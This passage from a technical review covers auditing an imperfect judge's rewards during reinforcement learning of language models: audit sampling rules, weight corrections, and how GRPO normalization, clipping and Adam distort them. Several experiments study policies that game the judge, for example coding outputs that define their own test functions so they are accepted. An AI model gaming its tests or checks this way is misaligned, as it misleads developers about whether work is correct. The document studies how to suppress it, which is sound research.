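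Here ε_i is a possible mistake in the squared error size of output i, and c limits the overall size of the mistakes. For a fixed ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the inner maximum, and the quantity to minimise becomes

Σ ê_i²/q_i + c √(Σ 1/q_i²).

The second term is a penalty on large audit weights. When c = 0, the solution is the targeted rule. As c grows, the solution moves towards uniform auditing, where the penalty is smallest. If the developer limited Σ |ε_i| instead, the penalty would be c times the largest weight. Li and colleagues also tried this and found that the square-root form worked best.

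In the example, the true mistake is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099 on each of 900 outputs, so c should be about 0.3. On the linear path, the method then sets ρ ≈ 0.6 and reaches the best possible variance of 186. If c is ten times too small or too large, the variance is about 262, well below the 441 of uniform auditing. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out labelled data. They warn that the method is sensitive to c, and that a bad value can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

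They also prove that, in large samples, the estimate has a variance no higher than that of either targeted or uniform sampling. The proof requires the chosen ρ to converge to the best one. They show that this happens if

- the estimated error sizes converge to the true ones and stay bounded,
- the sampling probabilities stay above some positive number along the whole path, and
- only one ρ is best, which holds for the linear and geometric paths when the targeted rule differs from uniform sampling.

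The condition on the error sizes excludes the example, where the error model stays wrong. The minimax step is meant for that situation, but the theorem does not cover a ρ chosen with a fixed c, because that ρ may not converge to the best one. The guarantee also applies to one large, fixed population, not to a training batch. The evidence that robust sampling helps when the error model is overconfident is therefore experimental.

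### The survey, census and text experiments

Li and colleagues tested robust sampling on the Pew survey and the census data from the earlier experiments, and on three text-labelling tasks. They compared it with uniform and fully targeted sampling over 500 trials. They measured the effective sample size, which is the number of labels that uniform sampling would need for the same variance.

On the survey, they estimated approval of Joe Biden's messaging and trained the predictor on either a small or a larger set of answers. With the small set, targeted sampling had a lower effective sample size than uniform sampling, and its effective sample size varied much more between trials. Robust sampling on the geometric path did better than both, even without the minimax step.

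Part of this gain may come from restoring a missing square root and have little to do with overconfidence. The targeted rule in that test was the min(p, 1 − p) rule described earlier, which lacks the square root, and moving halfway along the geometric path restores it. Li and colleagues also found that the geometric path did better than the linear one on this survey, as one would expect if the missing square root mattered.

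A further test on the survey avoids this ambiguity because it made the sampling probability proportional to an estimated error size. The researchers first labelled every item in a "burn-in" set, fitted the error model to those labels, and counted them towards the budget. After a short burn-in, targeted sampling had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, but it became the better of the two as the burn-in grew. Robust sampling with the minimax step was never worse than either, and the ρ it chose moved it from near-uniform towards targeted sampling as the error model improved. The census experiment showed the same pattern, and robust sampling did better than both alternatives.

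The text tasks used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence to estimate the share of right-leaning articles, the effect of hedging on politeness, and the share of headlines that contain misinformation. Targeted sampling, with probabilities proportional to one minus the stated confidence, was often unstable. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative, and sometimes much better. However, the targeted rule was a weak competitor because it again used an error probability rather than its square root.

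A synthetic test measured the gain on 7,000 items with a budget of 1,400 labels. The true error sizes were around 1 in one region of the data and 2 in the other, but the error model's estimates were 0.5 and 2.5. These estimates ranked the regions correctly but exaggerated the difference between them.

| Method | Effective sample size | Change from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,400 | 0% |
| Targeted | 1,213 | −13.3% |
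| Robust | 1,491 | +6.5% |
| Robust, allowing for mistakes only in the underestimated region | 1,495 | +6.8% |

With error sizes of 1 and 2, even perfect knowledge could raise the effective sample size by at most about 12.5%, and robust sampling achieved roughly half or more of that gain. Learning which region the error model underestimated added almost nothing.

### When past errors stop being a guide

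An error model can also be accurate on past data and wrong on new data. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, tested this in a synthetic pilot. Each pool had 4,000 records with predictions, and the goal was to estimate the difference in value between two product options. In one scenario, Gupta changed the true difference from 0.0065 to −0.104 without changing any visible records. The predictions still gave an estimate of 0.0105, which now pointed to the wrong option, and nothing in the unaudited data revealed the error.

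The table gives the results at 100 expected audits, over 1,000 repetitions, with the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Audit rule | Root mean square error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted by historical error | 0.0663 | 88.9% |
| Uniform | 0.0577 | 93.9% |
| Robust path | 0.0558 | 93.4% |

Based on the squared ratio of their errors, targeting by historical error would need roughly 32% more audits than uniform auditing to be equally accurate. Its intervals were also too narrow more often than they should have been, as expected when most samples miss the rare, heavily weighted errors. More conservative intervals always contained the true value but were often too wide to be useful.

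The robust path's advantage over uniform auditing is less certain. With 1,000 repetitions, each root mean square error has a standard error of at least about 2%, so the gap of 0.0019 is only about one standard error. The pilot is evidence that robust sampling protects against a stale error model, but not that it beats uniform auditing after a shift. Gupta built the scenario to be difficult, and used a linear path and a different set of possible mistakes from the one Li and colleagues recommend.

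All three audit rules still did better than the cheap predictions alone, which were off by 0.1145.

### Audit weights and policy weights

Reinforcement learning uses another kind of weight that can become very large. When a developer evaluates a new policy π′ on outputs written by an old policy π₀, each output needs the weight π′(y | x)/π₀(y | x). This ratio corrects for the difference in how often the two policies write the output, while the audit weight 1/q corrects for how often the expert checks it. If the current policy writes the whole batch, the developer needs only the audit weights.

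Large audit weights are easier to prevent, because the developer chooses q. The policy ratios depend on what the two policies write, and reducing large ratios does not supply the missing outputs. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, demonstrated this with five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They measured how evenly the weights were spread with

(Σ W_i)² / Σ W_i²,

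which is also called the effective sample size, although it differs from the measure that Li and colleagues use. Stabilizing the ratios raised it from under 1% of the sample to over 80%. Yet the reweighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. The old policy had rarely written the kind of response that was typical of the new ones. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave 94% accuracy.

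The formula is also useful for detecting problems with audit probabilities, but maximizing it is a poor way to choose them. In the example, it gives about 15 for the overconfident rule, 62 for the equal linear mixture, 71 for the best rule and 100 for uniform auditing. Because the formula does not include the residuals, uniform auditing gets the highest value even though its variance is more than twice that of the best rule.

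When a developer uses old audits to estimate the judge's error on the current policy's outputs, each audit must be weighted by the product of the two kinds of weight. For example, if an output had an audit probability of 0.05 and the current policy produces it five times as often as the old one did, its weight is 20 times 5, or 100. Reweighting can't account for outputs that the old policy never produced, so the developer needs new audits for those.

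## What does the training algorithm do with rare, large corrections?

The audit weight 1/q makes each reward right on average, but the training algorithm takes several more steps to turn rewards into a policy update. Linear steps, such as subtracting the group's mean reward, keep the average right. Division by the group's standard deviation, gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers are nonlinear and distort rare, large corrections the most.

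Li and colleagues prove that, for centred advantages without the division, the audit scheme affects the average gradient only through the products q_i(c_i − a). Here q_i is the probability of auditing accepted error i, c_i is the reward that error gets if the expert catches it, and a is the reward for an accepted output. In Countdown-Code, a full audit lowers the reward for accepted errors from 1.2 to −0.8, so the product is −2. An audit probability of 0.28 also gives −2 if a caught error gets −5.94.

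### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages similar in size across prompts, which lowers the gradient's variance and makes training more stable, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). But a large correction also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

Suppose one of K outputs gets a very low reward, −L, while the other rewards stay in their normal range. The group mean is then about −L/K. The caught output is about L(K − 1)/K below the mean, each of the others is about L/K above it, and the standard deviation is about L/√K. L cancels in the division, and the advantages approach

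−(K − 1)/√K for the caught output and +1/√K for the others.

Li and colleagues prove that no normalized advantage can be lower than the first of these values. With eight outputs, the limits are −2.47 and +0.35, no matter how small the audit probability or how large the weight.

The table shows a Countdown-Code group with four accepted errors and four honest failures. The audit has caught one of the errors at q = 0.28.

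| Output | Reward | Centred advantage | Normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught accepted error | −5.94 | −5.75 | −2.42 |
| Each uncaught accepted error | 1.2 | +1.39 | +0.59 |
| Each honest failure | 0.2 | +0.39 | +0.17 |

Averaged over the audit draw, an accepted error in this group has a normalized advantage of about +0.03, compared with −0.94 under a full audit and +0.94 with no audit. Although the corrected rewards are unbiased, training on them would barely discourage the errors. As q approaches zero, the average rises back toward +0.94, because audits catch errors less often and the limit stops the effect of each catch from growing to compensate.

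*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two outputs per prompt, GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference. Suppose one output is an accepted error, which the expert checks with probability q, and the other is an honest failure. The error's average advantage is then (1 − 2q)/√2, which is negative only if the expert checks more than half of such errors.

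Normalization can also cancel a correction completely. Some methods correct rewards for a judge's known error rates by multiplying every reward by one constant and adding another. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) shows that subtracting the mean removes the added constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier, so the policy trains on essentially the uncorrected advantages.

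Li and colleagues tested the effect in Countdown-Code with one training run per method. With corrected rewards and centred advantages, 0.8% of the outputs from the last ten steps were accepted errors. The share was 19.1% when they also divided the advantages by the standard deviation.

Because of the division, the average update also depends on whether audits cover single outputs or whole groups. Li and colleagues compared the two at an audit probability of 0.4 on LeetCode programming problems, giving caught errors a fixed reward. With a reward of −11.5, training with single-output audits ended with 39 and 32 percentage points fewer accepted errors than training with whole-group audits in two seeds (training runs with their own random draws). With a reward of 0, the difference was small and varied in sign. Single-output audits spread the heavy penalties over more groups, and each penalty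 also shrinks the positive advantages of uncaught errors in its group.

Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does, but other steps can still bias the advantages. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that keeping only groups with both successes and failures biases them, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

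### Correcting the advantages instead of the rewards

A developer who wants to keep the division can apply the audit weight after it, using the correction for whole groups described earlier. Li and colleagues credit this group-level correction to a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman. Let A_i(judge) be the normalized advantages from the judge's rewards, and A_i(audit) those from the fully audited rewards. The policy trains on

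Â_i = A_i(judge) + (Z/q)(A_i(audit) − A_i(judge)),

where Z and q now refer to the draw for the whole group. Both sets of advantages are fixed before the draw, even though nobody knows the second set yet. Z/q averages 1, so Â_i averages A_i(audit). The division happens inside each set, where there are no large weights.

In the group from the table, accepted errors have an advantage of +0.94 under the judge and −0.94 under a full audit. With an audit probability of q = 0.28, their corrected advantage is +0.94 if the group is not audited and 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 ≈ −5.75 if it is. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average −0.94, the same as under a full audit.

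The program must not normalize again afterwards, because that would bring back the limit of −2.47. Subtracting the group mean again has no effect, since both sets of advantages already add up to zero. The method also needs a label for every accepted output in a selected group, because one missing label would leave the second set of advantages unknown.

The correction keeps the average gradient right, but it can produce advantages far larger than normal. GRPO's own clipping step limits how much an update gains from changing an output's probability, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that it does not limit the advantage. In the first update after sampling, the policy has not yet changed, so the full advantage enters the gradient.

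### Gradient clipping

If the total gradient is longer than a fixed limit, gradient clipping shortens it to that limit. Suppose the gradient has one component, and a positive value makes accepted errors more likely. Without an audit it is +1, and a full audit would change it to −1. With an audit probability of q = 0.1, it is +1 in nine batches out of ten and 1 − 2/0.1 = −19 in the tenth, so it averages −1, the same as with a full audit.

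If the program clips the gradient at a length of 1, the average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8, so training makes the errors more likely. The average is positive for any clipping length below 9. It equals the full-audit value only if the clipping length is at least 19, because then nothing gets clipped.

The same thing can happen at the end of training, when the average gradient should be zero. In an example from *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), the gradient for a parameter x is x + r with a small probability ω and x otherwise, so the best value of x is −rω. If the clipping length adapts so that only the rare gradient gets clipped, x can settle at 0, which would be the best value without the rare gradient.

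*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) calls this bias unavoidable when gradients are noisy, because the average of the clipped gradients differs in length and direction from the clipped average. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) shows that the bias is small if the noise is nearly symmetric, since clipping then removes similar amounts on both sides. Audit noise is very lopsided when q is small, with many small errors in one direction and a few large ones in the other. A longer clipping length helps. According to *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026), if the noise is bounded and the clipping length is large enough relative to it, the average clipped gradient still points in a direction that improves the objective.

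Large batches also reduce the problem. Li and colleagues clipped gradients at a length of 1.0 in all their runs, but at the start of their Countdown-Code runs, nearly every step contains many corrections. About 65 of the 256 outputs in a step are accepted errors, and auditing with probability 0.28 catches about 18 of them. The problem is worse for the confident outputs in the earlier 1,000-output example, because under the overconfident error model most batches contain no correction for them and the rest contain one with a weight of 72.

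### Adaptive optimizers

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how much weight older gradients have in m and v, respectively. With β₂ = 0.999, v covers roughly the last 1,000 updates.

In the example with gradients of +1 and −19, suppose Adam does not average the gradients (β₁ = 0). If v also has no memory, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. The average move is then +0.8, as with clipping at 1, and training goes the wrong way. If v has a very long memory, √v is close to the root mean square gradient, √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 19²) ≈ 6.1. The average move is then −1/6.1 ≈ −0.16, which is in the right direction, but training removes the errors about six times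 more slowly than under a full audit, where the move would be −1. The slowdown is smaller when other sources of noise already make v large.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, prove that Adam can fail when large gradients are rare. In their example, the gradient is C, a number larger than 2, at every third step and −1 at the other two. The large gradient points the right way and outweighs the other two combined. But if Adam averages squared gradients over a short enough period, it divides the large gradient by almost C and ends at the worst allowed value of the parameter. *AdaShift* (2018) attributes this failure to each gradient contributing to its own divisor, which gives a large gradient less effect relative to its size than a small one.

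Whether Adam diverges depends on its settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, note that Reddi and colleagues fixed β₁ and β₂ before choosing a problem on which Adam diverges, while practitioners tune the settings for a given problem. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges at least to the neighbourhood of a solution if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. With a small β₂, it can diverge. The threshold is higher for smaller batches, so Zhang and colleagues advise raising β₂ as batches shrink. Rare audits, like small batches, make gradients more uneven, so the same advice probably applies.

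Li and colleagues used β₂ = 0.999 in Countdown-Code, where each run had 80 optimizer updates, and β₂ = 0.99 in LeetCode, where each run had 40. In both cases, v averages squared gradients over a window longer than the run. Adam is therefore more likely to have slowed the corrections in these runs than to have reversed them.

### The training runs of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues trained policies that had already learned to exploit the judge, to see which audit schemes would stop them. In LeetCode, an output can define its own test function, which the judge then runs. The problem's real test suite acts as the expert.

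| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small adapter | Qwen2.5-3B, training all parameters |
| Outputs per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Accepted errors at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward if accepted | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for an honest failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Target reward for an accepted error | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of accepted outputs audited | 33% | 28% |

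Each run lasted 40 steps. The main comparisons used three seeds, and many others used one. The researchers recorded the methods and decision rules for each comparison before starting its runs.

The target rewards come from a formula that Li and colleagues call the reflected penalty. If an accepted output gets a and an honest failure gets b, a caught error gets 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. Suppose all the accepted outputs in a group are errors and the expert catches all of them. Giving them b would make all the rewards equal and the advantages zero, so the group would not affect the update. The reflected penalty instead reverses the sign of every advantage.

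In LeetCode, the penalty mattered even with full auditing. When caught errors received b, accepted errors still made up 1.4% to 21.1% of outputs in the last ten steps, depending on the seed. With the reflected penalty, there were no accepted errors in those steps.

Li and colleagues' method, here called the fewest-first rule, audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest accepted outputs, until the budget runs out. The rule is biased because it does not weight the corrections by 1/q and usually gives groups with many accepted outputs no chance of an audit. However, it uses labels where normalized advantages are large. In a group of 16 where the rejected outputs have equal rewards, a lone accepted output has an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight accepted outputs has 0.97. Catching a lone accepted error and reversing its advantage therefore changes the update far more per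 label.

Li and colleagues prove that the rule minimizes the average advantage of accepted errors in a batch if audit decisions depend only on the number of accepted outputs, caught errors get a fixed reward, and a label does not become more valuable as more outputs are accepted. On saved batches from both tasks, the rule was optimal among such schemes in 123 of 144 cases and very close to optimal in the rest.

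### Audits without weights

In the first comparison, caught errors received the fixed reflected penalty, and only the choice of outputs to audit varied. On LeetCode, the fewest-first rule brought accepted errors close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. When the researchers audited groups in random order, 36% to 52% of outputs in the last ten steps were accepted errors. The share was 46% to 56% with random audits of single outputs and 53% in a run with no audits.

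The unweighted rewards help explain why random audits failed. With a third of accepted outputs audited, an accepted error in LeetCode gets an average reward of 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5 − 3.5) = 1.52, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure. The fewest-first rule also leaves most accepted outputs unaudited, but it directs labels to the errors that training reinforces most. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its labels revealed an error, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. The budget was a share of accepted outputs, so it fell as the errors disappeared, and the rule used about half as many labels over the whole run.

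The policies also differed on new test problems, where about half or more of the outputs were accepted errors after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after the fewest-first rule. Accuracy was about the same, because many outputs in the randomly audited runs solved the problem and also defined their own tests. In the last ten steps of training, 84% to 95% of the outputs in those runs defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% under the fewest-first rule.

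In Countdown-Code, the one run with random group audits ended with 50% accepted errors and used 69% more labels than the fewest-first rule.

Weights became more useful as the budget fell. When Li and colleagues audited 10% of accepted outputs in LeetCode, the fewest-first rule left 40% and 45% accepted errors in two seeds. In one run each, multiplying the rule's changes to the advantages by 3.1 cut this to 0.04% with 456 labels, and the unbiased group-level correction left 0.8% with 540 labels.

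### Unbiased corrections in Countdown-Code

Li and colleagues compared the fewest-first rule with two unbiased methods, all at an audit rate of 28%. The first method corrected the reward of each audited output and omitted the division by the standard deviation. The second used the group-level correction with the same audit probability for every group. Both targeted the reflected penalty of −0.8.

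Both methods nearly eliminated accepted errors. Reward correction left less than 1% in every seed, and the group-level correction left 0.35% to 2.19%. But the policies solved fewer of the 1,000 test problems. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of the fewest-first rule, in percentage points.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction for single outputs | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
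| Group-level correction, uniform | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Full audit | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

For scale, the fewest-first rule solved about 52% of the problems in seeds 2 and 3, and reward correction solved about 41% and 45%.

On any given batch, the uniform group-level correction has the same average gradient as a full audit, but a full audit has no audit noise. If the average gradient had caused the uniform correction's loss of accuracy, the full audit should have lost accuracy too, but it stayed within about two points of the fewest-first rule. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to the randomness of the correction and the way it allocates audits. They have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

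Clipping and AdamW may be part of the explanation, because both turn noise in the gradient into bias in the parameter step. Every run used both, so these experiments cannot separate that bias from the direct effect of noisy updates. A run with a much higher clipping threshold or one with a plain optimizer would help.

The reward-correction runs left out the division, but that does not explain their lower accuracy, because the fewest-first rule did slightly better without it. In seeds 2 and 3, the rule solved about 54% of problems without the division, though its answers became longer.

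Long answers complicate the results. Reward correction left 3% to 14% of test answers unfinished at the length limit. In seed 1 of the group-level correction, 23% of answers were unreadable, nearly all because they reached the limit. Doubling the limit for the unfinished answers made almost none of them correct and left the gaps about the same. In seeds 2 and 3, where few answers were unreadable, the group-level correction was still about ten points less accurate on the readable ones.

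The same loss did not occur on LeetCode. The group-level correction left 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2% accepted errors in the three seeds and reached about the same accuracy as the fewest-first rule. But LeetCode is a weak test, because accuracy there hardly changed even when accepted errors were common.

### Unequal audit probabilities

The Countdown-Code run with unequal group audit probabilities also used the unbiased group-level correction. Groups with more accepted outputs had a lower audit probability.

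The general formula for unequal costs shows why the audit probability should fall as the judge accepts more outputs in a group. Suppose the accepted outputs in a group are either all errors or all correct. If the judge accepts some of the K outputs and rejects others, the squares of the normalized advantages add up to K − 1, regardless of how many it accepts. When the accepted outputs are all errors, the reflected penalty reverses these advantages, so the total change is the same size for every such group. But auditing a group with k accepted outputs takes k labels. The variance of the advantages is then lowest when q is proportional to √(ρ_k/k), where ρ_k is the share of groups with k accepted outputs in which those outputs are errors. If ρ_k is the same for every k, a group with one accepted output should be twice as likely to get an audit as a group with four.

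In that seed, the policy gained 6.8 points over the uniform group-level correction. This recovered most of the loss and left the policy 1.2 points below the fewest-first rule. Accepted errors in the last ten training steps fell from 2.2% to 0.3%.

This is the closest existing training test of whether unequal audit probabilities help, and it is weak evidence for following judge uncertainty:

- In its only seed, the uniform run had the 23% unreadable answers, and unequal probabilities removed nearly all of them. The uniform runs in the other two seeds lost accuracy with few unreadable answers, and nobody has tested whether unequal probabilities would help there.
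- The probabilities depended on the number of accepted outputs. The judge only accepts or rejects, so it had no confidence score to use. The probabilities also left out the gradient norms that the best rule includes.
- Including the labels that Li and colleagues used to choose the probabilities, the run took 6,748 expert labels, more than the 5,089 that the full audit used. A developer would have to reuse the probabilities in other runs to save anything.

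Better selection may still bring a large gain. In another single run, Li and colleagues selected groups by how much a full audit would change their advantages, which they could do only because they already had all the labels. This selection matched the fewest-first rule on errors and accuracy with 648 labels instead of 1,403.

### Calculations on a single batch and results over a whole run

The formulas for audit probabilities describe a single batch. Li and colleagues tested how well such calculations predict the outcome of training. They calculated the average advantage of accepted errors on about 1,000 prompts, using the policy from the start of each run. They predicted that accepted errors would make up less than 2% of outputs in the last ten steps if this average was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive. The predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, and for 13 of the 16 runs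 where they had been recorded in advance. The other three of those 16 runs ended between 2% and 10%.

The size of the advantage was a poor predictor of which scheme would train better. Li and colleagues designed a rule that allowed part of a group to be audited, and it gave accepted errors a more negative advantage than the fewest-first rule did. But in a LeetCode run that began from a later checkpoint, training with this rule ended with 48% accepted errors, compared with 31% for the fewest-first rule.

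Part of the reason may be noise that this calculation ignores. When the expert checks only some of the accepted errors in a group, the penalty falls on some of them at random. Moving the penalty from one of these errors to another changes the gradient, even though their average advantage stays the same. In Li and colleagues' measurements, this effect was 0.85 to 2.2 times as large as the update's average effect on the probability of accepted errors. Auditing whole groups avoids this noise, but the researchers could not show that the noise caused the worse result.

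### Projected audit correction

The correction of Moya and colleagues, which steers the update away from accepted errors, also includes a projection. Let g be the gradient of the probability that the judge accepts an output, and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Moving against h reduces errors, but it may also reduce correct outputs, because both depend on the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of h that points along g, and move against what is left:

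h⊥ = h − (g·h/‖g‖²) g.

This movement is at right angles to g, so to first order it does not change the total probability of acceptance. If the judge never rejects correct outputs, the accepted outputs are all the correct ones plus the errors the judge misses. Any reduction in accepted errors from the correction therefore produces an equal increase in correct outputs, to first order.

The correction must also overcome ordinary training, which may be making errors more likely. If λ is the strength of the correction, errors fall when λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds h·g. This result assumes exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, but in practice the developer can only estimate h from the audits.

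Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit task described earlier, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Each run had 20 rounds of 16 outputs. At the start, 30.5% of outputs on test prompts were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors. The table gives the final averages over five seeds, with standard deviations for correctness. The unprojected version moves against h itself.

| Audit probability | Correct, projected | Accepted errors, projected | Correct, unprojected | Accepted errors, unprojected |
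|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% ± 2.0 | 1.7% | 98.4% ± 2.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.9% ± 4.6 | 5.2% | 97.2% ± 2.0 | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 95.2% ± 2.1 | 4.4% | 96.1% ± 1.1 | 3.4% |

Plain GRPO ended with 97.2% accepted errors. Reducing the audit probability from 1 to 0.25 cut the average number of labels per run from 293 to 72 and lowered correctness by about two points. The projection did not improve the final result, but it helped earlier. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

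These runs do not test the effect of large audit weights. The program rescales each correction to a length based on the size of the optimizer's step. Every accepted output in a run has the same audit probability q, so the weight 1/q multiplies the whole estimate of h, and the rescaling removes it. The program applies the correction after AdamW's step, so neither clipping nor the optimizer can shrink it. A lower audit probability makes the correction's direction noisier and leaves more batches without a correction, but it does not make the steps larger. With about six accepted errors among 16 outputs at the start, auditing with probability 0.25 still catches at least one in about five of every six batches.

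The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy within one step when they trained all the parameters. They then adapted the projection to AdamW's rescaling of the parameters, so Moya and colleagues' guarantee no longer covers it. In a single run with 28% of accepted outputs audited, accepted errors rose to 64.8% in the last ten steps, compared with 15.2% for the unprojected version. Both versions keep the judge's reward for accepted errors, so every GRPO step still reinforces the errors that the correction is meant to remove.

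## When is it better to accept some bias in exchange for less noise?

An unbiased correction is right on average over many audit draws, but each training batch gets only one draw. If the correction is very noisy, an update with a small, steady error can be closer to the full-audit update than an unbiased one. In Countdown-Code, for example, policies trained with the biased fewest-first rule of Li and colleagues solved more test problems than those trained with either unbiased correction. Weight clipping similarly adds some bias to individual rewards to reduce their noise.

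Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt about the limits of unbiased corrections in evaluation. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many judge scores are available.

### Mixing expert and judge gradients

ABC-Align, the method of Frankel and colleagues, lets the developer choose how much bias to accept. Each batch has n outputs with expert labels and N outputs with only judge scores, and gives three average gradients:

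- g_E, from the expert labels on the n labelled outputs,
- g_J, from the judge scores on the same n outputs, and
- g_U, from the judge scores on the other N outputs.

The method combines them with two weights, a and b:

ĝ = g_J + a(g_E − g_J) + b(g_U − g_J).

Both judge gradients have the same average, so the b term averages to zero and affects only the noise. The a term corrects the judge, and at a = 1 the correction is complete, so the estimate is unbiased. The corrected reward under uniform auditing corresponds to a = 1 and b = N/(N + n). At a = 0 and b = 1, training uses only judge scores.

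Let B be the length of the difference between the average judge gradient and the average expert gradient. (Elsewhere B was the audit budget.) The variances of a single output's expert and judge gradients are σ_E² and σ_J², and C is their covariance. The mean squared error of ĝ is

(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²σ_J² + a²σ_E² + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²σ_J²/N.

Judge scores are cheap, so suppose N is large enough to ignore the last term. For a given a, the best b is 1 − a + aC/σ_J², and the error becomes

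(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n, where S = σ_E² − C²/σ_J².

S is the part of the expert gradient's variance that the judge's gradient cannot predict. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weight,

a* = B²/(B² + S/n),

with an error of a*S/n. Frankel and colleagues call this the oracle weight, because the developer does not know B or S and has to estimate them.

At a = 1 the error is S/n, the lowest variance this family of unbiased estimators can reach. More judge scores cannot lower it, and halving it takes twice as many expert labels.

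For example, suppose σ_E² and σ_J² are both 1, C is 0.8 and the batch has 25 expert labels. Then S is 0.36 and the floor is 0.0144. Using the expert labels alone would give an error of 0.04.

| Judge bias B | Error, judge only | Error, best unbiased | Best weight a* | Error at a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.5 | 0.0072 |
| 0.36 | 0.1296 | 0.0144 | 0.9 | 0.0130 |

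The mixture helps most when bias and noise are equal, and even then it only halves the error. When the judge is much better or much worse than that, the mixture barely improves on the better of the two simple choices.

The formula also treats each update separately. Over a run, noise partly averages out, but a bias in a constant direction remains. Suppose, as a simplification, that the gradient and the judge's bias stay the same for 20 updates, with B = 0.12. Using a = 0.5 each time gives a squared error of 0.0038 in the average update, about five times the unbiased estimator's 0.0007. The best weight for the 20-update average is B²/(B² + S/(20n)), or about 0.95.

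Frankel and colleagues recognise that their method leaves this bias. They propose a variant that estimates the judge's bias with a running average of g_J − g_E and subtracts (1 − a) times that average from each update. They prove that the remaining bias vanishes if the average tracks the judge's bias faster than the parameters change. Their experiments use the method without this correction.

### ABC-Align in training

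The experiments compare ABC-Align with an unbiased method that fixes a at 1 and tunes b during training. In one set of experiments, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs, updating only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model. They simulated the judge by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the human preferences. When 1% of the pairs had expert labels and 20% of the judge's labels were flipped, the reward model ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly with ABC-Align, 70% with the unbiased method and 64% when trained on expert labels alone.

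Part of the gap came from poor tuning of the unbiased method. With 5% expert labels and 10% flips, ABC-Align reached about 68% and the unbiased method about 64%. With the best fixed value of b, the unbiased method reached 67%, while the best fixed mixture that allowed bias reached 69%, so allowing bias added about two points rather than four.

Random flips are a mild test because they weaken the judge's average preference without reversing it. Frankel and colleagues also used real reward models as judges, whose mistakes were concentrated on certain styles of response. The table shows held-out accuracy with 5% expert labels.

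| Judge's agreement with humans | Expert labels only | Pooled labels, no correction | Unbiased | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the last row had random weights and agreed with people no more often than chance, so it had no useful information to add. ABC-Align still gained five points over expert labels alone. Shrinking the noisy expert gradient may have acted as regularization, which limits overfitting to a small labelled set. If so, some of the gain in the other rows may have the same cause.

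Frankel and colleagues also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained every weight of a 3-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the judge's labels flipped. With 5% expert labels, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy on held-out pairs, the unbiased method 69% and expert labels alone 64%. With 30% expert labels, the figures were 75%, 72% and 68%, in the same order.

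In the GRPO experiment, the policy wrote eight answers to each school mathematics problem. A reward model scored every answer, and a reliable correctness check also scored the answers to a small share of the problems. The method normalized the two sets of rewards separately before mixing their gradients, so dividing by the standard deviation caused no extra bias. Accuracy on new problems was 72.1% when 5% of the training problems had expert labels and 75.2% when 30% did, 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased method.

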